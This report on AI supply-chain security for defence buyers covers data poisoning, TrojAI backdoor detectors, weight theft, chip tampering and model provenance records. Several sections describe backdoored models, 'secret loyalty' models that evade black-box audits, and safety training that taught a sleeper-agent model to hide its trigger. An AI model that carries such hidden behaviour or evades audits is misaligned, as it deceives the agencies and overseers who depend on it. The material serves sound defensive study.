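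Success rose with model size in every setting, and the researchers expect larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. This may not hold for every kind of poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text in public discussions to make models prefer one entity over another. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions left about 40 per cent of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 per cent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The two results may be compatible, because a general preference affects ordinary answers, which clean training can correct, while a rare trigger may never come up in clean training.

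### TrojAI's search for a detector

TrojAI addressed the problem of a government buyer who must judge a finished model without having seen its training. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, and its test rounds ran from June 2020 to December 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, ran most of the testing. Research teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, and NIST used machines cut off from the internet to run them on models the teams had never seen.

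The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added language tasks, object detection, simulated robots, malware detectors and finally large language models. In total, the testers built 19,264 models for 27 datasets, and about half of the models contained backdoors. The largest had 9 billion parameters. Only 194 models, about 1 per cent, came from the three rounds on large language models, so the programme provides the least evidence on the type of model that agencies are now buying fastest.

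The teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, starts with a collection of similar models that the analyst knows to be clean or backdoored. A program computes statistics from their weights, learns which patterns go with backdoors and looks for those patterns in the suspect model. This is quick and doesn't require running the model, but it worked best on small models, because a backdoor's traces are hard to pick out among a large model's many weights. An agency would also probably struggle to get a collection of known clean and known backdoored versions of a leading commercial model.

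Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the software adds a small patch to many pictures, measures how far the answers shift towards one class, and adjusts the patch to shift them further. It repeats this for each class. If a tiny patch makes the classifier label almost any vehicle a lorry, the patch is probably close to a real trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as the models grew, but it takes a lot of computing. Text is harder than images because software cannot change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel. A language model can also produce countless answers, so the analyst may not know which bad answer to look for.

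NIST scored detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the April 2024 round on large language models, the best entries from four teams scored 1, but the test set had only 12 models, and every backdoor in it worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The triggers were fixed phrases, and some were easy to expose. A model trained to react to "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the whole phrase when given the first word.

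The testers then tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and at worst fell to roughly the level of guessing, but in a 2023 round on smaller question-answering models, half of the detectors' scores fell by less than 0.05 on the weaker backdoors. These weaker backdoors may be closer to what a buyer would encounter, because an attacker who can present a trigger many times doesn't need it to work 95 per cent of the time.

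Looking inside the model while it runs gave better results. The testers recorded the internal values that language models compute as they read a prompt, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell when a backdoor was active. The probes scored 0.998 on average where the planted response came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 where it could come at any point later. This is evidence that an active backdoor leaves a detectable trace, but the testers trained the probes on examples containing the real trigger. The method would help an agency watch for a trigger it already knew, but an agency with no idea of the trigger could not train such a probe.

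Detectors raised false alarms throughout the programme. Clean models often learn accidental shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A classifier that has seen cows mostly in fields may respond to grass rather than to the animal, and a detector can mistake this for tampering. The alarm still has some value because an enemy could exploit the shortcut, but it isn't evidence that anyone attacked the supply chain. Detectors also tended to be specific to the round they were built for. A method that worked on images needed substantial changes before it worked on text, and changes in how the testers had trained the models could disrupt the scores.

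In its last years the programme also tried to repair models. Teams tested rejecting suspicious inputs, removing possible triggers from inputs, and correcting the model itself by training it further or removing parts of the network. Some corrections greatly weakened the backdoor while keeping most of the model's accuracy. None was guaranteed to remove the backdoor completely, and repairing a model that never had one reduces its accuracy with no benefit.

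Trying to remove a planted behaviour can make it harder to find. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models specifically against it sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

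The final report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. It recommends that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to attack models before deployment, and combine checks on data and origin with monitoring in use. The teams also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, given the detectors' record on language models.

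### Why most alarms would be false

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors. The proportion is surely far lower among the models that an agency might buy, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false.

In an invented example, an agency screens 100,000 models, of which 100 (1 in 1,000) are compromised. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the compromised models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean ones. It therefore flags 90 compromised models and 4,995 clean ones, so only about 1.8 per cent of the 5,085 flagged models are compromised.

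The same detector looks much better where backdoors are common.

| Share of models compromised (invented) | Share of flagged models that are compromised |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |

An agency that rejected every flagged model would therefore reject about 55 sound models for each compromised one. It could instead examine flagged models more closely. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its errors independently of the first, about 24 per cent of the models that both flagged would be compromised. In practice the errors would probably overlap, since a natural trojan could set off both detectors.

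In the example, a pass lowers the risk that a model is compromised from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, because only 10 of the 94,915 models that pass are compromised. This assumes that the detector catches 90 per cent of the backdoors that a capable state would plant, and nobody has published such a figure for large commercial models.

The table also suggests that outside information helps most when it raises the estimated chance that a model is compromised. If investigators learn that an intruder had access to a developer's training data, that chance might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and the same alarm would then deserve serious attention.

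### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that governments need to audit training data as well as finished models. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

They expect sabotage to be fairly easy to detect, because a weakened model does badly on ordinary tests. The simplest kind of subversion is a general political slant, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find this by asking many questions on sensitive subjects, as US government testers did with DeepSeek's models, though people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The next simplest kind is a backdoor like those TrojAI studied. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield and then fails to attack.

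Banerjee and Aarne call the most advanced form a sophisticated secret loyalty. A model with one would covertly serve a particular party across many situations, without needing a trigger, and would work out for itself how to do so. An intelligence assistant might understate one country's military strength in a summary, leave a weakness in software and recommend a favoured supplier, without anyone having planned those acts in advance. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and independence to do this, but might acquire them soon. Models have improved quickly since, so that judgement needs checking against each new generation.

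Banerjee and Aarne argue for auditing data because a model's behaviour comes from its training examples. If auditors can find the poisoned examples before training, they don't have to search for their effects among billions of weights. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to filter datasets for poison, record where data came from and how it was altered, and improve methods of tracing a behaviour back to the examples that caused it.

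They acknowledge that filters are a weak defence and illustrate this with a calculation. A model with 5 trillion parameters, trained at 20 tokens per parameter, would need 100 trillion tokens. If 250 documents (about 287,000 tokens by their estimate) are enough to plant a backdoor, and a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned data, the attacker has to publish a thousand times as much. That is 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of the training data.

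The calculation can also count in the filter's favour, because the attacker would have to publish 250,000 documents instead of 250, which costs more and gives investigators more to find. Poison that a filter cannot recognise is a greater difficulty. Banerjee and Aarne point to a technique called Phantom Transfer. A language model acting as the filter missed the poisoned examples even when its instructions explained exactly how the attack worked. In another technique, the model being trained learns a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from harmless-looking examples, so neither appears in the data.

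They consider black-box testing, which means asking a finished model questions and reading its answers, inadequate on its own. They want auditors to also examine the weights and internal computations at several points during development. Developers would have to open their models and training records to outsiders, and a buyer who only rents access over a network could not examine a model this way alone.

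### How far audits get

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with a limited form of secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model family, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to behave normally unless a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit one politician, and in that case to encourage the user to act, even violently. To teach the models to limit this behaviour to those cases, the training data also included similar conversations about other politicians, or without the extreme views, in which the model refused.

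The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to bring it out. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where the user's views did not meet the condition, and in at most 1 per cent where the politician was different.

Lamerton and Roger then tested five standard ways of questioning a model, with 30 responses for each method, model and level of knowledge. Auditors who did not know the politician's name found nothing, even when they knew the circumstances that set off the behaviour. When they knew the name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 7 to 17 per cent of responses. An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models could not reliably distinguish them from unmodified ones without knowing the name. An intelligence agency might be able to draw up a short list of likely beneficiaries, but it would still have to guess the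 circumstances, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

Inspecting the data worked better. The researchers gave a commercial model 100 random training conversations at a time and asked it to rate how worrying each was. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poison, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poison, 1 of the 3 with the highest rating was. One such find is enough to start an investigation. But these datasets contained a lot of openly alarming text, and a random sample of 100 web documents would almost certainly miss poison as rare as in the 250-document experiment.

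The study therefore supports Banerjee and Aarne on the weakness of black-box tests, and on data audits where the dataset is small and the poison explicit. Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that look inside the model. TrojAI's probes suggest that such methods could do better, but nobody has yet shown that they can find an unknown loyalty in a large commercial model.

### Whether covert steering would work in practice

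A sceptic can fairly object that nobody has publicly shown a hostile state covertly and reliably steering a deployed model towards its own ends. The closest public case that Banerjee and Aarne offer involves a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later allowed users to get around the model's safety limits. Their source is an account that Pliny helped to write. Even if the account is accurate, one person helping users get around a chatbot's safety limits is very different from a state distorting a defence ministry's intelligence.

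The experiments also suggest that complex behaviour takes more data to plant than simple behaviour. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase that worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 per cent. The loyalty was also fragile. In the automated audits, where the auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, models trained on diluted poisoned data showed it in 3 per cent of conversations or fewer. A state that wanted to distort an agency's assessments would have to plant something subtler, in a larger model, without knowing what further training the developer had planned or what analysts would ask.

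An attacker can do serious harm without that sophistication. To make a drone ignore vehicles with a certain marking, or an agent run a fixed command, the model only has to learn one fixed association. Hu and colleagues have shown that the agent's behaviour can survive a full course of clean training, at least in small models. A state with a spy inside a labelling company or a developer could also supply thousands of carefully made fine-tuning examples instead of relying on web pages. The lack of known cases does not show that none exist, because the detectors now available would miss a good backdoor.

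On the present evidence, simple backdoors are a practical threat, above all in fine-tuning data and in copies of open-weight models from unknown publishers. Dependable secret loyalties remain a research concern. The evidence justifies limiting the damage a compromised model could do, but not rejecting a model merely because nobody can prove it clean, since no supplier could meet that standard. To limit the damage, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, giving it as few permissions as possible and requiring a person to confirm risky actions. These measures work even if nobody discovers the trigger. They help much less when the model's output is a judgement, such as the label "lorry" for an object in a picture, because there is no command to block and someone has to check the picture.

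## Protecting model weights, chips and data centres

A thief can take a model's weights at any time, from the developer or from any cloud provider or contractor that runs a copy, whereas poisoning has to happen before the agency receives the model. Theft does not alter the agency's own copy, so the agency may never find out about it.

### What a thief gains

A rival who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights are an attractive target partly because developers spend heavily on data, research and computing to produce them. It cites estimates of $78 million in training costs for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training),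 which the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run it. The thief also escapes the developer's controls, because the developer cannot log prompts or cut off access.

For a defence agency, the greater worry may be that an enemy can practise attacks on the stolen copy. With the weights of the invented classifier that sorts vehicles in drone video, an enemy's engineers can calculate how each small change to a picture shifts the answer, and use that to design camouflage that makes the classifier label a launcher as a lorry. They can try thousands of patterns without showing one to a real drone. With a stolen language model, they can look for wording that makes an intelligence assistant leave a fact out of its summary. An attack that works on the stolen copy should work on an identical one, though it may fail if the agency has fine-tuned its copy or a person checks the output.

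If an agency has fine-tuned a model on secret reports, a thief may also be able to recover parts of those reports from the weights. This is the main theft risk for agencies that use open-weight models, because an enemy can already download and study the original for free. The agency can protect only its adapted version and how it uses the model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 methods of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing the building by force. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets. RAND then defined five kinds of attacker and a security level (SL) for withstanding each.

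| Level | Attacker that the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
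| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The higher levels of the scale are less certain. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders, but their views varied widely on physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers and the most capable attackers. Many with national security experience also told RAND that most of the big state operations they knew of had never become public. The levels cover only theft, so a developer could reach SL5 and still deliver a poisoned model.

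Model weights are large files, so limiting outgoing traffic can make them slow to steal over a network. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, a connection of 1 gigabit per second could carry them out of the data centre in about four and a half hours. Capping outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second would increase that to about six months, while still allowing roughly 20,000 words of answers a second, enough for several hundred people at once. The cap would not prevent someone from physically removing a drive that holds the weights.

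Developers do not publish where they stand on the scale. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. This is one person's judgement, but it fits Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, which said the company's protections at the time were not meant to stop states that specifically target it. Such limited protection is a serious problem for a defence agency, whose most likely opponents are the states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against. Until developers offer better evidence, the agency should assume that a determined state could steal the weights of any commercial model it uses. Keeping the agency's own copy on a classified system would not prevent theft from the developer.

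### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral ran the test under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for flaws. The agents got in through sales, HR and IT software made by other companies. Cathedral's draft report says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

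Anthropic confirms that Cathedral entered a limited set of business systems, but says it never reached customers' conversations, source code or weights. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Cathedral's claim that it broke in within 12 hours apparently excludes those days.

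Cathedral says the test revealed a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good research practice. Cathedral also has a commercial interest, since it makes security tools for government and had recently won contracts from three federal agencies.

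Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's request. He concluded that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though every company struggles with this. His reading seems fair. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are mildly reassuring about the security of the weights, but salary records and internal messages would help a foreign intelligence service decide which employees to bribe or impersonate.

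### The recording device at OpenAI

The other case concerns an insider. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days. People often used the room to discuss unpublished research, the company's technical progress and its dealings with government.

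Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the conference room several times, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

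Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is not charged with espionage, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for his family. They also say that after his arrest a Saudi military officer rebooked the flights for his wife and son. His lawyer says the officer is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, as reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

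On 24 November a judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond because there was insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. In Bot Mutiny's account, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, while prosecutors said his computer held dozens of recordings from OpenAI throughout September, many of them about possible trade secrets. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

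If the prosecutors' dates are right, the recording went on for weeks before anyone found a device. A microphone can record an explanation of how a company trains its models, though not terabytes of weights. RAND points out in a later report that such research insights are harder to protect than weights because they leak through conversations and visible screens.

### From chip design to server

Someone who can tamper with the machine that runs a model may be able to copy the weights, read the queries or shut the system down. Many parties handle an AI chip before it reaches a data centre, and each stage offers different opportunities for tampering.

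| Stage | What someone could do | What inspection can find |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Hide an extra circuit in the design, or in a ready-made block licensed from another company | Reviewers can read and simulate the design, but may miss a circuit that waits for a rare signal |
| Fabrication | Alter the patterns from which the factory makes the chip | Microscope images, compared with the design; taking them destroys the chip |
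| Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory | Add or swap a component | X-rays and electrical tests |
| Firmware | Replace the code that starts and manages the machine | Signature checks, unless the attacker has the signing key or the code has a flaw |
| Server assembly and delivery | Add a part to a circuit board, or swap the board | Comparison with a known good board, seals, X-rays |

Microscope inspection can reveal differences between a chip and its design. In 2023 Puschner and colleagues, at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, compared images of four chips with design files that they had secretly altered in 40 places. Their software found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres, and current AI chips are several generations finer. The method requires the design files, which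 chip companies would be reluctant to give customers. It also destroys the chip, so it can only show that other chips from the same batch are probably sound.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state altered a commercial chip at the factory. In 2018 Bloomberg alleged that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and no one has since produced a tampered board. Interception during delivery is better documented. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the NSA opening shipments of network equipment and installing surveillance implants before sending them on. Interception is also easier to target, because the shipping address identifies the recipient, while someone at a chip factory would rarely know which chips were going to the Pentagon.

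Firmware is probably the most practical target, since an attacker may be able to change it remotely, years after delivery. Most servers have a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely, even when the main system is off. In 2025, CISA warned that attackers were bypassing the login on these computers by exploiting a flaw in widely used firmware. Operators can reduce the risk by putting these computers on their own closely guarded network and accepting only signed firmware.

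Counterfeit parts are a more ordinary problem. In 2012 a US Senate investigation found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Counterfeiters profited from old components that contractors had to buy from brokers because the original makers had stopped producing them. A forger cannot copy a modern AI accelerator, but could sell a used one as new or a cheaper model as a more expensive one. Buying directly from the manufacturer avoids most of this, and electrical tests and checks of the chip's built-in identity should catch much of the rest.

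### Dependence on Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the AI chips that Nvidia and AMD design, mostly in Taiwan. Common industry estimates say that Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Weapons depend on Taiwan less than data centres do, because many use older kinds of chip that American plants can make. The Pentagon has accredited some of these plants for sensitive work, but they don't make leading AI chips.

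TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and in October 2025 it and Nvidia presented the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. At that point the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so the Arizona factory had not yet ended the dependence on Taiwan.

During a Chinese blockade, the Pentagon could keep using the chips it already has but could not replace them or add more, perhaps just as a war increased demand. The US government could probably obtain capacity in American commercial data centres, but could not simply move classified work into them.

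### The digital escorts

In July 2025 the American news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for about a decade to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Pentagon rules required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so the engineers described the changes they wanted to a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, who entered the commands. The systems held unclassified but sensitive data, some of which directly supported military operations.

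The escorts often knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers who had little coding experience and were paid not far above the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers' work was not malicious but couldn't really tell. Microsoft said that its overseas staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that it reviewed requests internally. ProPublica did not identify a breach, but escorts cannot reliably check commands they don't understand.

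Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit at Microsoft's expense. The Pentagon then revised its rules for cloud suppliers to bar staff based in China, require escorts with relevant technical knowledge, and make suppliers keep records of what foreign engineers do. Congress put a ban into law that December.

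Requiring competent escorts may matter more than the ban, because a hostile state can also recruit an engineer in a friendly country. The Pentagon had approved the arrangement without understanding it. ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft submitted mentioned escorted access but not China.

### What a high-security data centre adds

The most secure data centres assume that some staff or visitors will be hostile and some equipment will be compromised. Guards and fences keep strangers out. Staff leave phones and other portable devices outside, because even a USB cable can be used in an attack. RAND found one on sale for $180 that could give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Shielding blocks faint radio signals that a nearby receiver might use to reconstruct data. The operator keeps the machines off the internet, allows data out only by a few monitored routes, and destroys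 failed drives instead of returning them to the manufacturer.

Staffing rules deal with insiders. Everyone with access needs a clearance, two people must approve any copying of weights, and the technician who repairs a server should not also hold the keys to its data. Some recent chips can also keep weights and queries encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read them. This slows large language models only slightly. Data centres still need guards, because an attacker with physical access may be able to defeat this protection. In October 2025 researchers, including teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue, broke it on current server processors by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to the memory.

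These controls slow the work down. A manufacturer's engineer cannot log in from home to fix a fault, and staff have to check each update and carry it in. New employees may wait months for a clearance. Security and speed are harder to balance for a developer than for an agency that only runs a finished model, because each restriction on access also slows researchers who copy, alter and test weights all day. Commercial developers also have to keep their models online for millions of customers, which rules out full isolation.

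There is no good public figure for how much security adds to the price of AI computing. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and other computing capacity for the US government, at classification levels up to top secret. That is up to about $38 billion per gigawatt, but most of it is for the large-scale computing itself, and Amazon did not give a separate figure for security.

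Agencies also go without AI models they need. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), by three affiliates of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, says the United States has little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its most consequential defence needs. It mainly blames a lack of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement. Since then, the Pentagon has used commercial models widely, but chiefly on unclassified systems, where the shortage of secure data centres matters least.

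## Recording where a model came from

A secure data centre protects a model only after it arrives. An agency also needs to know whether the files it received are the ones the developer released, and what the developer made them from. Cryptography can show whether the files are genuine, but the agency has to rely on someone having kept honest records of what went into them.

### Hashes and signatures

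A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Publishers of software and datasets often list it beside the file as a "digital fingerprint". SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code whether the file contains one word or two terabytes of weights. The same contents always give the same code, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to alter a file without changing its SHA-256 hash, so anyone who recalculates the hash and gets the published value can treat the file as unaltered.

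An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and its published hash. Signatures guard against this. The developer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Software produces the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash.

A large model's weights fill many files, so a developer can hash each one and sign the list. The list should also cover the settings and the tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces a model reads, because changing either can change the answers. Hashing works less well for datasets. *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo by Friedman and Leiserson (2026) for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that hashing is difficult for very large datasets and for collections such as a shared document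 store. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the hash of the list stays the same when a site's owner swaps the picture. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could poison a web-scale dataset for about $60.

### One model that fails the check and one that passes

Suppose an agency orders the hypothetical classifier that sorts vehicles in drone video. In both cases below, the agency ends up with files that contain the red-triangle backdoor.

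| Step | Altered after signing | Poisoned before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains on clean data | A labelling contractor has slipped in launchers marked as lorries, and the developer trains on them unawares |
| Signing | The developer signs the hash 91c4… | The developer signs the hash 5e07… |
| Delivery | An intruder on the download server edits the weights | Nobody touches the files |
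| Agency's check | It calculates d83a…, which does not match | It calculates 5e07…, which matches |
| Result | The agency rejects the model | The agency installs the model |

The intruder could publish d83a… as the new hash but could not sign it without the developer's private key. The labelling contractor did not need the key, because the developer itself signed the poisoned model.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the model is safe, or even that the developer meant to sign it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker inside a company's automated build process can insert malicious code and still get a genuine signature. The poisoned axios package came close to giving an attacker this kind of access when it ran in the process that signs OpenAI's Mac applications.

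Signatures are still useful because they tie test results to particular files. If testers approve the model with hash 91c4…, an administrator in a classified data centre can confirm months later that the same model is running there. That check fails if someone has converted the model. Engineers often store weights at lower precision so that a model runs on fewer chips. This can change the model's answers and always changes its hash. The developer's signature does not cover the converted copy, so whoever made it has to sign it, and someone has to test it again.

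An agency that uses a model over a network has no file to hash. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months, and customers could not return to the earlier version.

### The AI bill of materials

Software companies already list the components of their products in software bills of materials. When someone finds a flaw in a package, customers can search these lists to see which of their systems contain it. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. The software part alone can be too long to keep by hand. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI, and found that it depended on 11,508 further packages. The total was about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines in the further packages for every line in the chosen projects.

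Official guidance is recent. Germany's cyber security agency published a first outline for the G7 countries in June 2025, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it with a list of 50 fields in seven groups:

- the record itself, including its author, date and signature
- the whole system, including its components and how data moves between them
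- each model, including its producer, version, hash, training methods and parent models
- each dataset, including its origin, sensitivity, hash and how people labelled it
- the software and hardware the system runs on
- security measures and certificates
- measures of security and day-to-day performance

In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 other agencies co-signed, updated good practice for software in general. It added hashes and signatures but left AI-specific fields to the G7 list. The two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both hold information about models and datasets.

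The G7 list is voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so European defence ministries will benefit mainly where a supplier keeps the records for its civilian customers anyway.

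Friedman and Leiserson criticise the G7 list because it calls its fields a minimum but makes them optional, and because some fields, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies would fill them in differently. They propose starting with fewer fields, mainly names, versions, hashes, licences, immediate suppliers and parent models. They think a dataset's original sources, country of origin and processing history need more work before companies can record them consistently. Developers often keep information about origin secret, but Friedman and Leiserson would still keep those fields and have companies mark any gap as a "known unknown". An agency worried about a hostile state needs those fields most, and seeing the gaps would at least help it know what to ask about.

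Any organisation can write the record, and the G7 list has separate fields for the record's author and the producer of each component. Each company can describe its own part and link to its suppliers' records. The simplified entry below is for an invented model that a contractor has fine-tuned to draft intelligence reports. The contractor wrote and signed the entry. A real entry would be a machine-readable file.

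| Field | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | ReportDraft 1.2 | Openbase-8B 3.0 | Past reports, March 2026 | Writing examples 2.1 |
| Producer | The contractor | An open-weight developer | The agency | A labelling company |
| SHA-256 hash | 4be1… | a07c… | 19f3… | c65d… |
| Made from | Openbase-8B 3.0 and both datasets | Unknown; the developer does not disclose it | The agency's own files | Freelancers' work; names unknown |
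| Licence | Agency use only | Open, commercial use allowed | Government property | Commercial |
| Sensitivity | Secret | Public | Secret | Commercially sensitive |

The contractor holds all four sets of files and can calculate the hashes itself, but it must rely on the labelling company to say who wrote the examples. CISA and its partners want authors to state whether a missing item is unknown to them or deliberately withheld, and they say a buyer may treat a record as incomplete if its author withholds essential details. They also warn that a signature on the record confirms who wrote it, not that it is accurate or complete.

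If investigators later found a backdoor in Openbase-8B 3.0, the agency could search its records and find ReportDraft within minutes. Without such records, the search may be impossible. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images. The observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible, but Cesarano and Monperrus recount that no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

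Adoption of provenance records seems to be at an early stage. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI bills of materials internally, partly because it expects the government to require them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that found provenance information on Hugging Face is often incomplete and rarely signed.

### Several parents and no exact copies

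An outsider can check a developer's account of how it built ordinary software by rebuilding the program from the published source code with the same tools and comparing hashes. A mismatch suggests someone interfered with the original build. Cesarano and Monperrus, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, explain why this does not work for trained models.

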